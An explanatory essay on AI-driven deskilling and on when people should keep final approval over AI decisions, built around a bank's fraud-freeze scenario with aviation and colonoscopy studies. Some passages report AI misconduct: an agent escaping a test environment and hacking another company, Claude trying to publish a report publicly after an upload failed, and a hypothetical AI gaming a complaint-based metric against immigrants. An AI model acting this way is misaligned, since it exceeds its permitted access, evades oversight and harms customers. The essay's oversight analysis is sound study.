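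The effect of AI on learning also depends on the kind of help it gives. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, also in the review, unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam results by 17% compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), but it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

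*Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, suggests that training programmes should set clear benchmarks for finding polyps by eye before they introduce AI. The bank could similarly have new officers decide their first few hundred files without AI, with feedback on each.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of why automation erodes skill comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. A psychologist at University College London, she was writing mainly about industrial plants. Her argument has four steps:

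1. Designers automate what they can, and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves. Both fade without use, and people build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the results.
3. The automation now does the work that used to provide this practice.
4. Something has usually gone wrong when the person takes over, so they need more skill than usual after getting less practice than usual.

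Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that their successors would not have those skills. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

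The argument applies only partly to the bank. An officer who reads each file and records a first judgment gets some practice every day, and she has minutes to think, while a plant operator may have seconds. Tom, who approves without opening the file, gets no practice. Bainbridge saw the same problem with operators who had to keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her argument doesn't predict how quickly people lose a skill, or which skills they lose first.

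### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying which automated systems they could use. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. When they flew arrivals without an autopilot or a display showing which way to steer, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed from the assigned altitude on 5. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised flying that way.

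The pilots' thinking skills were worse. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the whole sequence with no significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The researchers also secretly made one altimeter faulty. All 16 said that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

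At the bank, Ines will probably always be able to open a file and find a payment. She is more likely to lose the skills an approver needs, such as thinking of other explanations for the payment and noticing when two facts don't fit together.

Nobody tested these pilots before they started using automation, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they failed. The pilots who said they sometimes practised diagnosing strange instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which is a reason for the bank to vary its practice cases.

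Regulators treat hand-eye and mental skills differently. As Casner and colleagues explain, American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual rules, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which takes more thought. This difference fits the results of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills survived, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position deteriorated significantly.

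Those limits ensure that a pilot has flown recently, but an airline pilot can fly every week with the autopilot on. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore gives airlines advice on manual flying. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA drafted this advice because of persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), contains recommended practices rather than binding rules.

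bLizZuE, in *AC 120-123*, a post on a forum for pilots, quotes some of them. Airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically, through whole departures and arrivals, and to practise with different combinations of automated systems switched off. The bank could borrow that idea by hiding only the AI's recommendation on some files and also hiding its analysis of the transactions on others, since an officer may lose one skill and keep the other.

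### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI turned on or off according to the date, and doctors still did about half their procedures without it.

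The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in unaided colonoscopies during the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Based on sampling error alone, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

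Something other than the AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some of the reasons for the examination, but not for differences they hadn't recorded.

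The results with AI do not settle the question. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The rates with and without AI could both be lower because the patients changed, or because doctors lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The Polish doctors were already doing half their procedures unaided, so if inattention was the cause, scheduling more unaided work might not have helped.

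*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

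| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the most procedures. But for the experienced doctors, the trial can't rule out a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

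Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. This is only mildly reassuring for the bank, because its officers, like the Polish doctors, will go back to using the AI, in their case on the next file.

The Polish centres scheduled work without AI, though they did so to test the AI rather than to protect anyone's skill. None of these aviation or colonoscopy studies compared different amounts of practice, so the bank can't use them to decide whether officers should work unaided on 2% of their files or 20%.

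### When the help disappears

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI avoid the problem of changing patients, but they usually last minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants solved fraction problems. Some had a chatbot primed with the answers for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the chatbot solved 74% and skipped 11%.

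Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. They kept 97% of the people with AI and only 74% of those without it, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

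People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the participants had probably got used to quick answers and put in less effort when the answers stopped, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. The same could happen at the bank, where officers might do worse in the first hour of an outage than on the second day. A short unaided session straight after AI-assisted work would measure that adjustment as well as the officers' skill.

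Results with AI are also a poor guide to what people can do alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when most of them could ask an AI for help. Predictions of performance in the last period based on the middle one were about 6% too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking held them back.

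A simple reminder may reduce the problem. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, September 2026) reported a trial with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an AI that gave complete answers only on request. Everyone then took a test alone. Between practice problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had asked for so far and what that meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on how well they understood the problems. Others earned more points for using less help. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for general guidance at most, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

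The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Someone who would otherwise have solved 50% of the test problems would solve about 60% with the messages. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either result.

The bank could send officers a similar message at almost no cost, such as "You opened the AI's summary before the transaction history in 31 of your last 40 files." However, the participants were practising a school skill and could choose how much help to request, while the bank's officers get a recommendation on every file whether they want it or not.

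### A schedule for the bank

The bank could combine randomly chosen unaided cases with separate practice sessions:

1. Each month, software picks 50 of each officer's files at random, two or three a day, and withholds everything the AI produced about them.
2. The officer decides, enters the probability that the case is fraud, and gives a reason. The software locks the entry.
3. If the AI agrees, the decision takes effect. If it doesn't, a second officer reviews the file with the AI's reasons before anything happens to the account.
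4. The bank adds the true outcome when it learns it, and reports the results every six months.
5. Separately, each officer spends two hours a month on about 12 difficult closed cases, and discusses each one with a colleague straight afterwards.

Software should select which files officers review without the AI, because officers might save these files for quiet afternoons and managmight leave out the most valuable customers. As with first judgments, the bank would have to mix in unflagged accounts.

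A bank that already collects first judgments still needs unaided files, because officers who know the AI's answer will follow may take less care with their first judgments, as the doctors reading mammograms did. If officers are more accurate on unaided files than in their first judgments, they are taking less care when they expect the AI's answer. The second officer in step 3 weakens this comparison, because officers may also rely on her to catch their mistakes.

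Under this schedule, the AI still picks most of the accounts that officers see, so they never practise finding fraud among thousands of ordinary customers. Once a quarter, the bank could have them spend a day searching a random batch of unflagged accounts. They would find little fraud, but the bank would learn whether they still know how to search for it.

### How many cases it takes

Small samples give imprecise scores. If an officer is right in a share *p* of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

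1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Earlier, the officer's first judgments were right in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%. The margin at that level of accuracy depends on the number of cases:

| Unaided cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points |
| 900 | 2.3 points |

After a month of 50 cases, her true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Detecting a decline is harder, because both scores being compared are uncertain. If her accuracy really fell from 85% to 80%, comparing one month with another would reveal it only about one time in ten. The bank would need about 900 cases before the fall and 900 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a fall from 85% to 75%, it would need about 250 before and 250 after.

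Researchers also need many cases to detect a small change. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 1,376 colonoscopies in each period, half from each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%.

At 50 cases a month, one officer needs 18 months to reach 900. Three officers together need six months, but the combined figure describes the team, so one officer's improvement could mask another's decline. The monthly cases can therefore reveal a collapse in an officer's judgment fairly soon, but not a modest decline.

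Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often an officer freezes innocent customers' accounts, the error that matters most to customers. She could beat 85% by freezing every flagged account. Among 50 random flagged files, only about five belong to innocent customers. If she cleared three of the five, her true rate of clearing innocent customers could be from about 15% to 95%. The bank should therefore add a yearly test on closed cases, with many more wrong freezes than she would normally see. With 200 wrong freezes in the test, a rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

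An officer's score may fall because fraudsters have become harder to catch, rather than because the officer has lost skill. To check, the bank could divide its closed cases into two sets of similar difficulty, A and B. Some officers would take set A this year and set B next year, and the others would take them in the opposite order. If officers do worse in the second year whichever set they take, harder cases can't be the explanation.

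Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against using the gain from AI advice to judge whether a person's skill has changed. The officer's accuracy rose from 85% to 90.5% once she saw the AI's advice. That gap shows how much the AI adds now, but it would grow if either the AI improved or she got worse. To find out how using the AI has affected her skill, the bank has to compare unaided work with other unaided work. Trattner recommends testing people on new cases after a delay and comparing them with a group that practised without AI.

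### Scoring confidence

An officer who is wrong but unsure is safer than one who is wrong and certain, because she is more likely to ask for help. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, captures this difference. It is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the case was fraud and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

On the disputed £4,200 file, Ines first entered "leave open" with 70% confidence, which is a 30% probability of fraud. The case turned out to be fraud. Suppose she and Tom judge that file and two others, and reach the same three verdicts, but Tom is always certain:

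| Outcome | Ines's probability of fraud | Ines's score | Tom's probability of fraud | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30% | 0.49 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Innocent | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.18 | | 0.33 |

Each of them got one file wrong, but Tom's score is worse because he was certain about it.

The bank needs a benchmark to interpret these scores. Someone who answered "90%" for every flagged account, without opening any files, would score 0.09, because 90% of those cases are fraud. If an officer scores worse than that over a large sample of flagged files, their estimates are less useful than that constant answer. Three files are far too few to judge anyone. The score also combines two abilities, telling fraud from innocence and knowing how sure to be, so the bank should check each officer's calibration separately.

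### Is it right to withhold a better tool?

Working without the AI can lead to more mistakes, which may harm customers or patients. If the officer is right 85% of the time alone and 90.5% with the AI, deciding 50 files a month alone produces about three extra mistakes. In medicine, a mistake could mean a missed cancer. Budzyń and colleagues cite a summary of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate of finding adenomas by 8.1 percentage points, so a patient seen on a day without the AI might go home with a growth that it would have marked.

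The Polish researchers considered this acceptable because colonoscopies with and without AI were both part of routine care. That defence will weaken if AI becomes standard, since a colonoscopy without it would then be less than the usual care.

A better defence is that unaided work protects other people later. The officer currently catches 60 of the AI's 100 wrong freezes each month. If she lost enough skill to catch only 50, ten more innocent customers would lose access to their money every month, which is worse than three extra mistakes. But this defence depends on unaided work preventing the decline, which the studies above don't establish, and on the bank still needing her skill, which may stop being true as AI improves.

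An organisation can avoid much of the harm of working without the AI by using closed cases and simulations. Closed cases are the best material for practice because mistakes on them harm nobody and the answers are known. They are less useful for measuring judgment, because officers know that nothing is at stake and last year's frauds may not resemble this year's. Simulations can include events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but they leave out whatever their designers didn't foresee.

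A second reading lets people work alone on live cases, with the AI or a colleague checking the result before it takes effect. It suits bank files and X-rays, which can be reviewed again later. It is harder to arrange for a colonoscopy, because if the AI finds a missed polyp on the recording afterwards, the patient may need another procedure.

The bank should therefore have its officers practise on closed cases and use live files only for measurement, with a second reading whenever the officer and the AI disagree. It should leave out urgent cases, such as a large transfer that is about to go through, even though its results then won't cover them. A hospital that can't check an unaided result in time to help the patient would do better to keep its doctors in practice with recordings and simulators.

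## Whether people should keep the final say when AI is more accurate

Keeping officers' skills up makes sense only if the bank still wants their approval. The bank's current AI is right 90% of the time. If a new version is right 99% of the time, the officer will probably block far more correct freezes than wrong ones, and the bank will have to decide whether she should keep the final say.

### The break-even condition

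Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and the approver blocks a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. Blocking a wrong recommendation avoids harm *A*, and blocking a right one causes harm *B*.

The AI is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the approver avoids an average harm of (1 − *p*)*cA* per recommendation. She also causes an average harm of *pfB*. Approval therefore improves results only if

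(1 − *p*)*cA* > *pfB*

If the two harms are equal, they cancel out, and the condition becomes

*c* ÷ *f* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the approver has to be more than nine times as likely to stop a wrong recommendation as a right one. When *p* is 0.99, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The bank's officer stops 60% of wrong freezes and 5% of right ones, so she is 12 times as likely to stop a wrong one. She improves results with the current AI, but she would make them worse if the AI were right more than about 92% of the time.

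The table shows what she would do with 1,000 recommendations. Her approval helps if the harm of a wrong freeze, relative to that of a missed fraud, is above the value in the last column.

| AI is right | Wrong freezes she stops | Frauds she lets through | Share of her overrides that are right | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 57% | 0.75 times |
| 95% | 30 | 48 | 39% | 1.6 times |
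| 99% | 6 | 50 | 11% | 8.25 times |

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, requiring the officer's approval helps when more than half of her overrides are right. To check this, the bank needs to learn the true outcome of each case she overrode, but not how many wrong freezes she missed.

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose the bank estimates the average harm at £500 for a missed fraud and £2,000 for a wrong freeze. With the current AI, the officer's approval is worth £97,500 a month before her salary. With the 99% AI, her approval costs £12,750 a month. But if the bank raises its figure for a wrong freeze to £10,000, because some customers lose their homes, her approval is worth about £35,000 a month even with the better AI. The bank has a financial reason to choose the lower figure, because it bears most of the fraud losses while the customer bears most of the harm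 from a wrong freeze.

The officer could also adapt to a better AI by overriding it only when she has hard evidence, such as a land register entry that names the payee. Suppose she then stops 20% of wrong freezes and 0.1% of right ones. She is 200 times as likely to stop a wrong freeze as a right one, so her approval helps even when 99% of the AI's freezes are right. But each month it spares only two innocent customers, lets one fraud through, and takes 167 hours of reading. An approver who overrides only on strong evidence can avoid making a very accurate AI's decisions worse, but she may improve them too little to justify the time.

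### Experiments in which people decide last

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

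That average hides two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the tasks, from researchers who used the same design and equally accurate AIs, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
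| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human approval of AI recommendations works worst where the AI most outperforms the people approving them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same loss in *AutoAnalysis*, a new synthesis limited to generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Earlier evidence had given some reason to think the loss was disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

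The 0.35 is less certain than the 0.53. It comes from only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because it picks the better performer after the results are known. A bank may not know in advance whether its AI or its officer is better. The experiments measured things like accuracy, speed and quality, and a combination that is less accurate could still cause less harm if it avoids the worst mistakes.

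Some experts easily pass the break-even test. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. That is more than 550 correct overrides out of roughly 640, and the AI alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. The article doesn't explain who decided whether the radiologists or the AI was right, but the radiologists would have to be wrong far more often before requiring their approval stopped helping.

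### The argument for removing approval

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five premises:

1. In past cases, the AI caused less harm alone than with a person approving its recommendations.
2. More time, better training or better information for approvers wouldn't reverse this at a reasonable cost.
3. Future cases will be similar enough for the AI's advantage to continue.
4. The comparison counts every harm that matters.
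5. An organisation should use whichever procedure causes the least harm.
6. Therefore, the organisation should let the AI act without a person's approval of each case.

Anthropic accepted a version of this argument for everyday coding when it made an automated check the default, after the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The meta-analyses support the first premise for many tasks in which the AI is better, though the scans show that it can't be assumed. The second premise is weaker because most experiments gave people ordinary advice, and few tested reviewers who had enough time, independent evidence and a strong counter-argument. Still, the trials in which people judged first give little reason to expect a large improvement.

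People who accept both premises can still reject the conclusion, either because they doubt that the AI will remain more accurate or because they think other things matter besides accuracy.

### When a good record misleads

An AI that was right 99% of the time last year might be right only 70% of the time on a new kind of payment. At 70%, an approver needs to be only about 2.3 times as likely to stop a wrong freeze as a right one to improve the results. The officer would meet that threshold if she judged the new payments as well as she judged the earlier ones.

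A person who approves an AI's recommendations might not judge unfamiliar cases better than the AI does. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and others, published in 2021, that gave people and an AI unfamiliar kinds of examples on three difficult tasks. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Approval is therefore a better safeguard against the AI's mistakes in new cases when the approver can find out something the AI doesn't know, for example by phoning the customer.

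Mistakes that affect many people at once are another reason for caution. Two AIs might each wrongly freeze 120 accounts a year. One makes about ten of these mistakes a month. The other makes none until December, when a faulty update causes it to freeze the accounts of 120 employees of the same hospital on payday. The break-even condition treats the two AIs as equal because it adds up harms one case at a time. But the second AI's mistakes may leave the hospital short of staff that week, because employees can't pay for petrol or childcare.

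Officers' mistakes are less likely to coincide like this, but that doesn't mean someone should approve every freeze. Three officers might each approve 40 of the hospital freezes without noticing the pattern. A manager who watches the daily totals could spot it sooner, and a cap on how many customers of one employer the AI can freeze in a day would limit the damage even if nobody noticed.

The record is least reliable if the AI is pursuing something other than what the bank wants. Suppose the bank trains its AI to maximise correct freezes, and counts a freeze as correct unless the customer complains. The AI could then score higher while becoming less accurate, by freezing the accounts of people who rarely complain, such as recent immigrants who speak little English.

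The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB warned that AI agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The article also describes an incident that July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

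The argument for removing human approval is weaker if the AI has the wrong aims, because its errors aren't random and may be most common where the officer is least likely to notice them. For the same reason, approval alone is poor protection, especially if the officer's only information comes from the AI. The bank also needs to restrict what the AI can do even when she approves.

### When accuracy isn't enough

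*p* has no meaning for decisions that have no correct answer, such as how many missed frauds the bank should accept to spare an innocent customer. An AI can predict the consequences of each choice, but it can't be 99% accurate about which consequences the bank should prefer.

This is a good reason for people to decide how the bank weighs the harms, but a weaker reason for them to approve each freeze, because once the bank has set those weights, whether a payment is fraudulent is a question of fact. Some cases do raise a new question of value, such as whether a prison should let a dying man go home to his family despite some risk that he will reoffend. A general rule might not cover his circumstances, and a more accurate prediction of the risk doesn't settle whether mercy justifies taking it.

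People affected by a decision may also be entitled to an answer from whoever made it. The World Economic Forum article describes Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions and corrects the model's outputs, so applicants at her bank have someone to complain to.

Defenders of automation can reply that the bank could name Diana as responsible for its loans but have her hear appeals instead of approving every loan. This may be enough for a small loan, but an appeal comes too late for a tenant who has already lost her home. Requiring human approval also harms other people. If the officer insists on approving every freeze by the 99% accurate AI, about 50 frauds get through each month, and those victims can also demand an explanation.

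The strongest objection to the fifth premise is that people should not hand over some decisions, even to a better decision maker. Pope Leo XIV (2026) said in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, that certain decisions must never be delegated. He warned that adding someone to a list of suspects or a border control database risks reducing that person to a piece of data. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him in English as saying that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight".

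Leo XIV's argument does not depend on how accurate AI is. He objects to giving AI systems legal personhood because people who suffer harm could be left facing a faceless entity, even if the system seldom made mistakes. He also wants institutions through which people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy. The oversight he describes could mean that a person approves each decision (in the loop) or monitors the system and can intervene (on the loop). His statement that some decisions must never be delegated suggests the stricter reading, at least for killing and imprisonment.

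Legitimacy is a related concern, especially for governments. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the authority to do so, and accuracy doesn't confer that authority. Someone who could predict guilt better than any jury would still have no right to convict people. But a legislature can authorise automated decisions, as the UK has done for many purposes, so legitimacy doesn't always require a person to approve each case. Legitimacy is a stronger reason to require human approval where the law gives a decision to a particular person, such as a judge, and people have accepted the system on that basis.

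Neither the Pope's argument nor the argument from legitimacy applies very strongly to a private bank's fraud checks. Freezing an account can do serious harm, but it is less severe than a prison sentence, and the customer can usually move to another bank. The case for having the officer approve freezes therefore depends more on how well she reviews them.

### Regulators who doubt case-by-case review

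Some financial regulators doubt that checking individual outputs is a good safeguard. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB think keeping overall accountability is more important. On this view, a bank that uses generative AI should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have before it used AI.

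At three roundtables in late 2025 on what was slowing AI adoption, banks and insurers told the Bank of England (2026) that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The firms may be right, but they would also save money if they needed fewer human reviewers.

Other officials worry that banks will remove people too quickly. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee work done by AI. Ruta Merkeviciute, the authority's head of digital finance, said its concerns extend to repetitive back-office tasks.

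Nobody in either group proposes leaving the AI unsupervised, so these positions are closer than they sound. In its final guidance, the FSB asks for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that determine when an agent must seek a person's approval. It also drops the June draft's suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". A bank that followed the guidance would have to decide which actions still need a person's approval.

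### Alternatives to approving each case

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That analysis was exploratory, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Still, it is a reason to consider arrangements in which the officer does something other than repeat the AI's work on every file:

| Arrangement | Example at the bank | What the bank gives up |
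|---|---|---|
| People set the rules | Directors cap freezes at 60 a day and exempt accounts that receive welfare payments | Judgment about a customer whose situation the rules didn't anticipate |
| People approve plans | An officer approves the AI's plan for investigating a suspected fraud ring | A check on each step, including steps that new facts have made unwise |
| People audit samples | A manager investigates 50 random freezes a month | The chance to prevent the harm, and most rare errors |
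| People see flagged cases | An officer rules only on freezes that a second model doubts | Any protection when both models make the same mistake |

Rules work best when the bank can describe in advance what it wants to avoid. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests requiring approval from one or two people before an agent makes a payment above a certain value, and a "kill switch" that stops the system or gradually returns work to people. Such limits hold even if officers are tired, but they can be crude, since a limit based on value doesn't protect a poor customer who loses her last £200.

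People reject plans more often than single commands in Claude Code, which suggests that plans are easier to question. The bank could require new approval before the AI does anything outside the plan, but that wouldn't catch bad work within it. An officer might approve "check whether these payees are connected" and never learn that the AI treated everyone with the same surname as one family.

Audits become less informative as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a random sample of 50 freezes will contain no mistakes about 61% of the time. If its error rate doubles, the sample will still contain none about 36% of the time, so the manager can infer very little from a month without errors. The bank would need larger samples, and it should also investigate every complaint. The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating reviewers too if they consistently approve an agent's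 recommendations without changes.

Sending only doubtful cases to the officer can change the break-even calculation. Suppose a second model flags 70 of the current AI's 100 wrong freezes and 80 of its 900 right ones. Among those 150 files, the AI is right only 53% of the time, so the officer helps if she is more than 1.14 times as likely to stop a wrong freeze as a right one. At her usual rates, the results would be:

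| | Innocent customers spared | Frauds let through |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, officer reviews everything | 60 | 45 |
| Current AI, officer reviews flagged files | 42 | 4 |
| 99% AI, officer reviews everything | 6 | 50 |
| 99% AI, officer reviews flagged files | 4 | 4 |

With the current AI, reviewing only the flagged files is better unless a wrong freeze does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missed fraud. The officer would have about an hour for each file instead of ten minutes, which could help her catch more mistakes. But she might block more than 5% of the right freezes, because the second model has picked out the ones that look doubtful. And 30 innocent customers would lose access to their money without anyone looking at their files.

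Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of this arrangement. When the automated check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, so a user who wants them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

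Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although the testers in its study caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check had missed. The break-even condition can justify this advice. Suppose that one in 1,000 commands that pass the check is destructive, and that a reviewer stops 5% of those and 3% of the safe ones. Review then helps if a destructive command does more than about 600 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If blocking a safe command wastes five minutes, the threshold is about 50 hours of work. Deleting a company's customer records could easily do more harm than that, but deleting a temporary file would not.
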